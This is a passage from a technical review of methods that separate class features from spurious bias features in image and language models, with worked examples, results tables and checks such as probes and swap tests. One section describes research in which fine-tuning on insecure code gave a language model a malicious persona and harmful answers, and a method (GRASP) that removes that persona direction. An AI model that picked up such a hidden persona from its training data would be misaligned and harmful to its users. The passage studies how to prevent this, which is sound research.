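| Independence given class and bias | bias labels, at least for some images | Biases that nobody has labelled can remain in z_i. |
| Independence given class only | none | The penalty can detect at most 0.08 bits of a two-valued bias at a 1% conflict ratio. |
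| VAE with a few corrective examples | a few hundred examples in which shape and colour vary separately | Biases that the examples do not vary can remain. |
| Chroma-VAE | a bias that takes little information to record, and a suitable size for z_b | The final classifier can use any bias left in z_i. |
| SiH | a bias that is easier to learn than the class | No term directly penalises bias in z_i. |
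| Pair guidance | a biased model that can find conflicting images | Aligned partners share the bias, and one region can contain both kinds of feature. |

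## How is the separation done inside large pretrained models?

DisEnt and similar methods train their encoders on the biased data. A large pretrained model such as CLIP has an encoder already trained on a much larger dataset, and its features usually represent both the bird and the background. Debiasing then means finding the directions in the latent space that encode the bias and keeping the classifier from using them, which requires little or no retraining of the encoder.

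*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) gave early evidence that a biased network contains both intrinsic and bias features. It kept the network's encoder and retrained only the last linear layer, on a small dataset in which background and class were uncorrelated. This matched or beat the leading methods of the time. Vitry and colleagues cite its worst-group accuracies as 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. A linear layer can only reweight the features the encoder supplies, so the encoder must already have contained the intrinsic ones. But assembling the small dataset requires bias labels, which the 2026 methods below try to do without.

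### Removing a direction

Suppose that moving a feature vector h along some unit vector b changes the background it represents. Subtracting the part of h that lies along b gives

P h = h − (b · h) b, with P = I − b bᵀ.

A linear classifier with weights b gives every projected vector a score of zero. The projected vectors lie in the classifier's null space, so this operation is called null-space projection. Usually, b is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to predict the bias attribute. One projection is often not enough, because other directions also partly encode the attribute, so *Null It Out* (2020) repeatedly trains a new classifier on the projected features and projects again.

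Separation is harder when class and bias are correlated, because a classifier trained to predict the bias may rely on features of the class. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that uses a cow's horns to predict a grassy background. Removing that classifier's direction from the representation would also remove information about the cow.

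A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Let the first feature be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second +1 for water and −1 for land. An ideal background classifier has weights (0, 1). One trained on biased data may also use the bird, with weights of, say, (0.6, 0.8), for which

P = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36].

After either projection, all four kinds of image lie on a single line. The table gives their positions on it.

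| Image | Features | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| waterbird on land | (1, −1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −1 | −0.2 |
| landbird on water | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.4 |

With the tilted direction, the two common kinds of image are 0.4 apart instead of 2, so a little noise would mix them up. The background also still affects an image's position, since waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water are in different places.

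The problem gets worse if the goal is to stop every linear classifier from predicting the background, because the projection must then remove the whole difference between the average water image and the average land image. If the classes are equally common and 95% of images show a bird on its usual background, that difference points along (0.9, 1). After the projection, those birds are only a nineteenth as far from the boundary as the rest. This is the linear version of the problem with making two correlated vectors independent.

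Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions once a linear classifier is refitted without regularisation. In the example, a different projection could send (0.6, 0.8) to zero while leaving the bird axis unchanged. The four positions would become 0.25, 1.75, −0.25 and −1.75, which are the old ones multiplied by 1.25, so a refitted classifier would make the same predictions. The choice of projection matters if the classifier stays fixed or its training includes regularisation. For those cases, the paper proposes a projection that preserves the features' covariance with the class.

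The main difficulty is therefore finding the right direction. Joint Subspace Estimation (Holstege et al., 2023) fits a class direction and a bias direction together and requires them to be perpendicular, but it needs labels for both. D2CP combines a similar idea with pseudo-labels.

### How D2CP finds the bias

D2CP comes from Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*. Its first stage guesses the bias attribute of every training image:

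1. Train an encoder together with a diffusion model. The encoder reduces each image to a set of numbers called concept tokens, and a shared layer expands token k into a vector E_k. The diffusion model has to reconstruct the image from noise with these vectors as its guide, which encourages each token to represent a separate property, such as colour.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier to predict the class from all the token vectors, using ordinary cross-entropy.
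3. In each class c, keep the images that this classifier predicts most confidently, and average each token vector over them to get Ē_{c,k}.
4. Score each token by r_{c,k} = |Ē_{c,k} · (w_{1,k} − w_{0,k})|, where w_{1,k} and w_{0,k} are the classifier's weights on token k for the two classes.
5. Keep the tokens that score among the highest in both classes, and use a threshold on them to give every image a pseudo-label of 0 or 1.

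The classifier decides by the gap between its two class scores, and r_{c,k} is the size of token k's average contribution to that gap. The method therefore selects the tokens that influence the classifier most, whether they represent the background or the bird. Like LfF, D2CP assumes that a network trained on biased data will use mainly the bias. This worked reasonably well on CelebA, where the pseudo-labels match the annotated gender of most faces.

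### Cross-projection between two branches

The second stage uses ViT-B/16, a pretrained image transformer whose weights stay frozen. It processes an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each patch. D2CP inserts 10 or 20 extra vectors, called prompts, into this sequence and trains only these and the classifiers, at most 0.22% of the model's parameters. One set of prompts is for the class branch and another is for the bias branch, so the same network turns an image into two feature vectors, h_y and h_a.

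Each branch has its own linear classifier, with weights W_y for the class and W_a for the pseudo-label. At every training step, D2CP computes the null-space projectors P_y and P_a from the current weights and applies each one to the other branch:

h̃_y = P_a h_y and h̃_a = P_y h_a.

The class classifier receives h̃_y, and the bias classifier receives h̃_a. Neither input has a component along the directions that the other classifier uses.

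The second projection can correct the tilt in the example. Suppose the class classifier has weights (1, 0). Then P_y deletes the bird entry from the bias branch's features, and the bias classifier receives only (0, 1) or (0, −1). Training can strengthen only its background weight, so its direction turns from (0.6, 0.8) towards (0, 1). As the direction turns, P_a removes progressively less of the bird from the class branch.

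This works only if the class classifier already points towards the bird. Suppose it has weights (0.8, −0.6) while the bias classifier has (0.6, 0.8). These are perpendicular, so neither projection changes the other classifier's output, even though both classifiers mix bird and background. Cross-projection keeps the two directions apart, but the pseudo-labels and the weighting of examples have to determine which perpendicular pair is right.

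Other directions may also carry the bias, since each projector removes at most two directions from a vector with hundreds of entries. *Null It Out* repeats the projection until no classifier can recover the attribute, but D2CP doesn't. D2CP also applies a direction learned from one branch's features to the other branch's features, which assumes that the direction means the same thing in both.

D2CP does the weighting with Group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss. Class and pseudo-label together define four groups. At each step, Group DRO multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a setting, and rescales the weights to add up to one. D2CP repeats this with a second set of groups, using pseudo-labels from XRM, an earlier method that also infers groups without annotations. Each branch therefore has two losses, and training minimises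 the sum of all four.

### D2CP's results

Zhao and colleagues tested D2CP on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and coloured digits. MetaShift has 3,499 photographs of cats and dogs, with the cats mostly indoors and the dogs more often outdoors. The coloured digits here form only two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, in red and green, with a conflict ratio of about 1%. The table gives worst-group accuracy, along with the best earlier results listed in the paper.

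| Dataset | D2CP | Best earlier method without bias labels | Best method with bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 91.8% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.2% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Two-class digits | 92.0% | 90.5% | 94.3% |

D2CP scores highest among the methods without bias labels on all four datasets, and on CelebA it nearly matches the best method that uses bias labels. Some of these leads are very small. On the digit dataset D2CP leads by 1.5 points, but the two rare groups in the test set have only 46 and 48 images, so a single image changes a group's accuracy by more than that.

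The comparison also mixes encoders, because most of the competing scores come from the original papers. The JTT scores, for example, match those Vitry and colleagues list for ResNet-50, an older and smaller network than ViT-B/16. D2CP trains without bias labels, but Zhao and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires bias labels.

Every row of the ablation uses the same encoder, which avoids the problem of mixed encoders. In the table, "mined labels" are the pseudo-labels from the concept tokens, and "second branch" is the bias branch plus cross-projection.

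| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Two-class digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| mined labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 87.2% |
| XRM labels | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% | 91.0% |
| mined and XRM labels | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| mined labels, second branch | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| mined and XRM labels, second branch | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |

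Most of the improvement came from having pseudo-labels of any kind. With the mined labels alone, adding the second branch lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 83.3% on Waterbirds and from 75.9% to 71.8% on MetaShift. The branch raised accuracy on all four datasets only when XRM labels were also used, by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CelebA and less than one point on the other two.

Errors in the mined pseudo-labels probably explain the drop on Waterbirds, because the same two-branch set-up reached 90.4% with the true background labels. If the pseudo-labels depend partly on the bird, the bias classifier's direction will too, and the projection will remove class information. On MetaShift, the standard deviation across the three runs was above 5 points in both versions without XRM labels, so the drop there may be due to chance.

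The ablation always adds the second branch and the cross-projection together, so it can't show whether a second branch trained on the pseudo-labels would have helped just as much without the projection.

The results also depend heavily on the number of prompts. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with 10 prompts, 67.0% with 15 and 75.6% with 20. On Waterbirds, using 15 prompts instead of 10 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, which erased most of the gain from the second branch. A user without bias labels would have no direct way to tell that 10 was the better choice.

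### Images that are too close together

Mertia and colleagues look for the bias in the distances between images, so they need neither a biased classifier nor pseudo-labels. Their main test is UrbanCars, where the task is to classify cars as urban or country, and the images are biased by both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

One study compared CLIP's features for pairs of images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Two images with the same class and the same kind of background had an average similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. The background therefore affects CLIP's features almost as much as the class does.

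As a result, the model represents some cars of different classes similarly. Of the 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, only 18.1% share a background or an object. Among the 986 closest pairs, 94.8% do, and almost half share both. If an urban car and a country car have the same background, one of them must be bias-conflicting, since that background is usual for only one of the classes. Close pairs from different classes can therefore help locate bias-conflicting images without bias labels, but they don't reveal which image in a pair is bias-conflicting.

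The method uses these pairs to train a single matrix W, which transforms CLIP's frozen features. With s for the cosine similarity of a pair after the transformation, the loss is

L = mean of max(0, s − m_push) over close pairs from different classes + mean of max(0, m_pull − s) over distant pairs from the same class.

The first term pushes close pairs apart until their similarity falls to m_push, and the second pulls distant pairs together until theirs rises to m_pull. W starts as the identity matrix, so it initially leaves the features unchanged. It has about 590,000 entries, while the encoder has roughly 300 million parameters. After training W, the researchers fit an ordinary linear classifier on the transformed features.

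On UrbanCars, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 38.7% to 81.2%, and overall accuracy from 81.2% to 90.6%. Both terms were necessary. In single runs, accuracy on the worst combination was 48.4% with the push term alone, 6.5% with the pull term alone, and 83.9% with both. The pull term alone presumably lowers this accuracy because it pulls together a class whose members mostly share the bias.

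Gains on datasets with one bias were smaller. At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, worst-group accuracy on BFFHQ rose from 78.0% to 84.0%. On Waterbirds it rose from 73.7% to 80.0%, and on BAR, at a conflict ratio of 1%, from 70.4% to 83.1%.

Methods that remove directions specified by text descriptions did worse on UrbanCars than no debiasing. One of them, PRISM, uses a language model to list likely biases and then suppresses the matching directions. With a linear classifier on top, it scored 3.2% on the worst combination. Giving it expert descriptions of the two real biases raised this to 17.7%, still below the 38.7% scored without debiasing.

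Mertia and colleagues suspect that the cause is an overlap between the two bias directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, of the other's length, and the classifier can rely on what remains. Projecting out both directions completely would avoid this problem but would risk removing more of the class information.

The benefit of the learned matrix also depends on the encoder. The next table gives accuracy on the worst combination in UrbanCars from single runs with three pretrained models. SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images and text, while DINOv3 was trained on images alone.

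| Encoder | No debiasing | With the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.7% | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | 62.9% | 87.1% |
| DINOv3 | 80.7% | 83.9% |

Switching from CLIP to DINOv3 without debiasing helped almost as much as debiasing CLIP. The single-run scores reported for the worst combination are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that the group has 62 images. If so, the gain with DINOv3 is two more images classified correctly.

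The method can't work at a conflict ratio of zero, because no two images from different classes would then share a bias attribute. The closest pairs would be close for some other reason, possibly a shared intrinsic feature. W also reshapes all the features at once, so it yields no separate bias vector that a person could examine.

### Concepts that a corrective step adds or removes

Vitry and colleagues look for bias in the mistakes a trained model makes on a held-out set with class labels. They keep both the encoder and the classifier frozen.

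The method first breaks the model's features into concepts. For each class, it takes small patches of the images the model assigns to that class and approximates each patch's feature vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors (ten for Waterbirds). The weights cannot be negative, so a concept is either absent or adds to the features. For example, one concept might correspond to open water and another to a bird's body.

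The method then asks how the features of each misclassified image would have to change for the model to get it right. If a is the image's feature vector and L the loss for its correct class, one gradient step gives

a′ = a − d ∇_a L,

where d is the step size. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the weights, whereas this step adjusts the features of one image and leaves the model as it was.

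An image of a waterbird that the model misses already shows the bird, so if the model relies on backgrounds, the image lacks water and the step adds the water concept. When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the bird is probably in front of water, and the step removes that concept. A concept's bias score is the average of the net share of missed images in which the step switches it on and the net share of wrongly included images in which the step switches it off.

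Suppose the water concept is active in 10% of missed waterbirds before the step and 80% after it, and in 90% of mistaken landbirds before and 30% after. Its score is (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65. The method treats any concept that scores above 0.55 as bias, subtracts it from the features of new images, and rescales those features to their original length. The table gives worst-group accuracy. As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

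| Dataset | Frozen model | Bias concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is the clearest, and overall accuracy rose there too, from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, the random control varied by almost 18 points between runs, so the method's 8-point advantage over it is weak evidence. The concepts found there also matched gender poorly. For example, one concept the method flagged for the class "blond" responds to patches of long blond hair, where the same pixels show both the class and a sign of gender.

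On the coloured digits, suppression lowered the model's accuracy. Vitry and colleagues think that colour and shape are so entangled in this network's features that removing the colour concept also removes information about the digit, as with the tilted direction in the two-dimensional example. Finding the concepts on a held-out set without colour bias lowered accuracy further, to 15.0%.

The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse. Its threshold of 0.55 relies partly on bias labels, because the researchers chose it after comparing scores with the known backgrounds in Waterbirds. The method is appealing because it needs almost no resources and shows a person which image patches activate each suspect concept. However, it corrects bias much less effectively than retraining the last layer on balanced data, which reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with a larger network.

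### Unwanted habits in language models

Fine-tuning a language model can create a similar problem. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model on programming answers with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a case of learning an accompanying feature. The task is to write insecure code, and the accompanying feature is the persona of a malicious programmer, which the prompt used to generate the data had built into every example.

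Because the persona is in every example, the conflict ratio is zero, and a method like LfF would have nothing to emphasise. The paper's method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the weights instead. It first fine-tunes the model in the usual way with LoRA, a technique that freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction ΔW to add to it. Up to scale, the analysis treats ΔW as the sum of the gradients from all training examples, and splits each gradient into a persona part and a task part. It then makes three assumptions:

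1. The persona is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, α_i u vᵀ, where u and v are fixed unit vectors and only the strength α_i varies.
2. The task is complex. Its average gradient μ spreads about evenly over r different directions, as one would expect if insecure code includes many unrelated kinds of flaw.
3. The persona is surprising to the pretrained model. Its average strength ᾱ is much larger than the total size of μ, and much larger than the random variation that is left after averaging over all the examples.

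Under these assumptions, the persona is the largest single direction in ΔW. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds that direction as a pair of vectors u₁ and v₁. If the random variation is negligible, the paper's theorem guarantees that

|u₁ · u| × |v₁ · v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ √r),

where 1 would mean a perfect match. If the persona's push is only twice as strong as the task's and the task has 25 directions, the bound is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For a task with a single direction, it would be 0 and guarantee nothing.

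The third assumption separates unwanted factors from ordinary ones. A pretrained model learns most from what it gave a low probability. If it gave a malicious tone a probability of 1% in coding answers, the loss for that tone would be −log 0.01, or 4.6, and the gradients would be large. For a tone it gave a probability of 90%, the loss would be only 0.1. The 2025 experiment provides some support for this, since the model did not become harmful in general when the same insecure code was presented as teaching material.

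GRASP doesn't measure surprise directly, but we can check whether one singular value of ΔW, which measures the strength of one direction, is much larger than the others. In the two smaller experiments, the largest singular value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second largest, and the remaining values declined smoothly. This shows that a single direction dominates, but not whether that direction represents the persona or the task.

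Once it has the direction, GRASP discards the first fine-tuned model and starts again. At every step of the second run, it removes that direction from the gradient G of each weight matrix:

G ← G − (u₁ᵀ G v₁) u₁ v₁ᵀ.

If u₁ and v₁ both pointed along the first axis, this would set the top-left entry of G to zero, so the top-left entry of W would keep its pretrained value. Null-space projection deletes a direction from the features, whereas GRASP only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. A model fine-tuned with GRASP can still use the direction as it did before fine-tuning.

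GRASP was tested on a 32-billion-parameter coding model for the insecure-code dataset and on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model for the other two datasets. "Misaligned" is the share of coherent answers to general questions that a judge model rated as harmful.

| Training data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary → GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insecure code | misaligned | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
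| bad medical advice | misaligned | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| right-leaning financial posts | probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

On insecure code, GRASP eliminated misaligned answers and kept nearly all of the task performance. A version that used labelled answers to find the direction gave 0.6% misaligned answers after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. The best earlier method, which also needs labels, reached 0.5% with a lower task score of 84.8%. The test had 800 answers, so the difference between 0.5% and zero is at most four answers.

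The medical experiment shows more of a trade-off. Removing the same direction from the model's activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the task score to 2.85. Removing it only when the model answers reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 questions.

In the political experiment, the model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. But the original model scored 1.69 on the substance of its financial advice, well above either fine-tuned version, and GRASP recovered only part of the quality lost by fine-tuning on these posts.

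Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose all three datasets because their assumptions plausibly hold there. They consider it a strength that the theorem guarantees nothing when the assumptions fail. But the algorithm always returns a largest direction, even then. If the task were narrow, such as always answering in French, that direction might be the task itself, and GRASP would then keep the model from learning it. They recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, so a person still has to recognise the bias.

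## How can one check that the split is real?

Two-branch methods also need inspection, because high accuracy on unbiased data does not show that the intrinsic vector z_i is free of the bias. A classifier can score well even if z_i encodes colour, provided it gives the colour almost no weight. For DisEnt, accuracy is even weaker evidence about z_i, because the intrinsic classifier C_i also receives the bias vector z_b. Colour left in z_i still matters, because swapped vectors are only conflicting if z_i leaves colour out, and a new classifier trained on the same z_i with biased data could start using the colour again.

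The benchmark in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* shows how far accuracy and separation can diverge. One of its tasks is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 when stroke thickness matches the class in 95% of training images. All the encoders have two parts and train with bias labels. "Rebalancing" repeats the rare combinations of class and thickness. MMD and distance correlation both measure dependence between the two parts, and training penalises that dependence. The last column shows how often a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly identified the thickness from z_i on balanced test images, where guessing gives 50%.

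| Training | AUC with the correlation reversed | Thickness read from z_i |
|---|---|---|
| no debiasing | 88% | 80% |
| rebalancing | 97% | 84% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 97% | 98% |
| distance correlation and rebalancing | 98% | 52% |

The last three rows are nearly equal on the hardest test set, but only the last has a z_i without readable thickness.

Language models can show the same mismatch. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied models that decide whether one sentence implies another. Such models tend to answer yes when the second sentence only repeats words from the first. On test pairs where that answer is wrong, an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 38.9% and one of the debiased models scored 75.3%. But a linear classifier detected the word overlap more accurately from the debiased model's vectors (93.6%)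 than from the ordinary model's (88.8%).

Of the available checks, plots of the vectors are the weakest, followed by reconstructed images, swap tests, probes, and controls that replace the pseudo-labels.

### Plots and reconstructed images

Lee and colleagues plotted DisEnt's vectors for coloured digits with t-SNE, a technique that reduces long vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. The z_i vectors clustered by digit and the z_b vectors by colour.

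A plot like this is only informative if colour and digit vary independently in the plotted images. Among aligned images, grouping by digit and grouping by colour give the same clusters. Even on unbiased images, t-SNE can hide a weak colour signal inside each digit's cluster. DisEnt's vectors have 16 or 512 entries, so they need a projection like t-SNE to be plotted. The medical benchmark avoided this problem by giving each part only two entries, which can be plotted directly. In its plots, visible grouping by the bias matched high nearest-neighbour accuracy.

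For the second check, Lee and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a decoder to turn the vectors back into images. They then combined z_i from one image with z_b from another. On digits, the colour followed z_b and the shape followed z_i. On BFFHQ, gender mostly followed z_b and age followed z_i, and they marked the faces whose age changed most clearly.

These images show that z_b contains colour or gender in a form the decoder can use, but they can't show that z_i lacks it. If both vectors contain colour, the decoder may still take it from z_b, and the split will look perfect. A stricter test would train a decoder on z_i alone and see whether it reproduces unusual colours.

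Inspecting a few sample faces also doesn't give an error rate. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) quantifies the check by swapping parts of the latent vector many times and using a pretrained classifier to identify what changed in each decoded result. Training that classifier requires labels for the relevant attributes.

Zhao and colleagues did a related check on D2CP. They replaced the concept token that the method had selected as the bias with the token from another CelebA face. The decoded faces changed gender but kept most other details, such as pose. This supports the choice of token, but it doesn't test the two branches that D2CP trains afterwards.

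### Accuracy after swapping

A swap test checks the split without a decoder by shuffling the bias vectors among test images and comparing each classifier's accuracy before and after. Lee and colleagues scored the intrinsic classifier C_i against the class and the bias classifier C_b against the bias attribute. Bias-conflicting images made up 0.5% of the training data for BFFHQ and 1% for the other two datasets.

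| Dataset | Class, original | Class, swapped | Bias, original | Bias, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.1% | 71.4% | 98.1% | 94.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 35.6% | 35.1% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| BFFHQ | 57.4% | 58.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Lee and colleagues take the small changes as evidence that the vectors are well separated. The strength of this evidence depends on the test images, which are not identified in the table. The researchers probably used unbiased test sets, because the class scores for digits and objects are close to DisEnt's scores on those sets.

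On unbiased images, though, swapping cannot show whether C_i relies on colour. Suppose C_i ignored shape and predicted the digit entirely from the colour in z_b. It would be right 10% of the time both before and after the swap, because the swap replaces one random colour with another. On aligned images, the same classifier's accuracy would fall from 100% to 10%.

The 4.7-point drop on digits must therefore have another cause. There is apparently a modest leak, either of shape information into z_b, which C_i was using, or of colour information into z_i, which C_i was comparing with the colour in z_b. The bias side looks better, since C_b classified the colour correctly 98.1% of the time on images where the digit did not predict it.

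The swap test is also less informative when the class score is low. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the score hardly changed after the swap, but it was only about 35% before it. A classifier that guessed at random would also score about the same before and after.

The result on faces is the most troubling. C_b's accuracy on gender was 49.0% before the swap and 51.6% after it, while guessing would give 50%. The DisEnt paper scores BFFHQ on the 500 faces in the conflicting half of its test set. The swap results seem to come from that half too, because all four figures are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 faces, and 57.4% is far below what even ordinary training reaches on the full unbiased set. With 500 faces, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so neither gender score differs detectably from chance.

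In that half, every face is a young man or an old woman. C_b can give only two answers, so whenever it is wrong about gender, it is right about age. A score of 49.0% for gender therefore means 51.0% for age. A pure gender classifier would score 100% for gender, and a pure age classifier would score 0%.

C_b more likely learned both age and gender than neither. The two attributes predict the same label in 99.5% of the training faces, and GCE rewards using either. On conflicting faces, they predict opposite labels and could cancel out. LfF's biased model also picked up signs of age on BFFHQ.

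In either case, C_b is not a gender classifier, although gender follows z_b in the reconstructions. These findings are compatible because the decoder learned to reproduce whole faces and could use any gender information among the 512 entries of z_b, whereas C_b learned to predict the age label. So z_b may well contain gender information mixed with signs of age. A classifier trained to predict gender from z_b would test this directly, but the paper does not report one.

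The mixing also affects training, since any conflicting face whose age C_b classifies correctly will tend to get a low difficulty weight.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen vectors to predict an attribute. To test for leaks directly, one can train one probe to predict the bias attribute from z_i and another to predict the class from z_b.

The data for a probe must be balanced. Suppose z_i contains only shape. At a conflict ratio of 1%, a probe could still predict colour with 99% accuracy, because each digit's shape indicates its usual colour. On balanced data, its accuracy would be 10%. Ordinary measures of disentanglement have the same problem, so Funke and colleagues calculate them on uncorrelated data, even for models trained on correlated data.

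The probe must also be new, because an adversary's failure during training does not show that the information is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder on tweets together with an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the tweet author's race while the encoder learned to prevent it. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished encoder's vectors, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

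The medical benchmark includes probes in both directions. The next table gives its results for chest X-rays, where the class is fluid around the lungs and the bias attribute is the patient's sex. The second method penalises the mutual information between the two parts.

| Training | Class from z_i | Class from z_b | Sex from z_i | Sex from z_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no debiasing | 68% | 63% | 85% | 89% |
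| mutual-information penalty | 80% | 50% | 52% | 90% |

Without debiasing, z_i predicted sex more reliably than the disease. With the penalty, predictions of sex from z_i and of the disease from the bias features were both close to chance. Making the two sets of features completely independent would have lost information, because sex and the disease were correlated in the training data. But this encoder was trained with labels for both, and training evidently struck a good balance between separating the features and keeping information.

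All four readings are necessary because a vector can hold the same information twice. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for gender in the vectors of the language model BERT in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They used a linear classifier to identify a small subspace that contained all the gender information a linear probe could read from the full vector. Much of that information could also be read outside the subspace. Finding the bias in z_b therefore does not show that it is absent from z_i.

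### Why a failed probe proves little

A linear probe can miss information that is present. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an example that applies to digits in two colours. Suppose one entry of z_i is 1 if either the digit is 5 or higher or the colour is red, but not both, and 0 otherwise. If digit and colour are independent and evenly split, this entry alone gives no information about colour, but combined with the digit it determines the colour exactly.

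Since z_i is supposed to contain the digit, a later network could combine the two and recover the colour. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would give every image a probability of 50%. A nonlinear probe could find the colour, and so could a linear probe fitted separately within each class. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) ran within-class probes on short biographies, with profession as the class and gender as the attribute to remove. Most of the removal methods passed the ordinary linear test but still leaked a lot of information about gender within classes.

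Nonlinear probes also differ in how much information they recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used three kinds of probe to predict race from the same tweet vectors after erasure. Guessing would give 50.1% accuracy. A four-layer network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. Using only the network would have made the erasure look better than it was. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), some earlier probes failed because they were hard to train, and the sensitive information was still in the vectors.

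*Excess Separability* (2026) calls a failed linear probe "weak evidence of absence". The failure shows only that a linear classifier could not recover the attribute from that layer.

A probe's high accuracy needs checking too, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Another baseline is the probe's accuracy on a network with random weights. Mendelson and Belinkov's probe detected word overlap with 59.7% accuracy even from such a network, so 50% was too low a baseline.

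Finally, a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this a main limitation of probing. A swap test on aligned images does measure use, at least C_i's use of z_b.

### Random and true bias labels

Methods that train on pseudo-labels can also be tested by replacing those labels and training again. Zhao and colleagues trained D2CP's two branches with random labels, the mined pseudo-labels, and the true bias labels, each time without the additional XRM labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with ordinary training for comparison.

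| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random labels | Mined labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 67.4% | 68.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Waterbirds | 75.0% | 75.3% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| Two-class digits | 9.4% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 92.8% |

With random labels, the two branches did no better than ordinary training, so the architecture and projection don't help by themselves, and the improvement depends on what the labels contain. The mined labels closed about 95% of the gap between random and true labels on CelebA and the digits, but only 53% on Waterbirds. Comparing the labels this way gives stronger evidence than a plot or a reconstruction, because it tests whether the discovered attribute is useful for debiasing. It doesn't measure leakage, so even the model trained on true labels would need a probe.

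A more direct check is to compare the pseudo-labels with the true labels. Zhao and colleagues report recall, the share of a group's images whose pseudo-label is correct, for each group in CelebA's training set.

| Group | Training images | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| women, not blond | 71,629 | 92.4% |
| men, not blond | 66,874 | 79.7% |
| women, blond | 22,880 | 98.7% |
| men, blond | 1,387 | 50.3% |

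About 88% of the pseudo-labels are correct overall, but this average hides the poor result for blond men, about half of whom were labeled as women. Blond men are the rarest group and the most important one to identify for debiasing.

The mined labels are far better than random ones, even though their recall on blond men is only 50.3%. They mark about 698 blond men as men, along with only about 300 blond women, so the resulting group of "blond men" is 70% correct. Random labels would also put about half the blond men in that group, but with some 11,400 women, so only 6% of it would be correct. This probably explains why D2CP could do well on CelebA despite the low recall. A report on pseudo-labels should give both the recall for each group and the share of the pseudo-group that really belongs there.

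### A protocol

Someone with a trained two-branch model could run the checks in this order:

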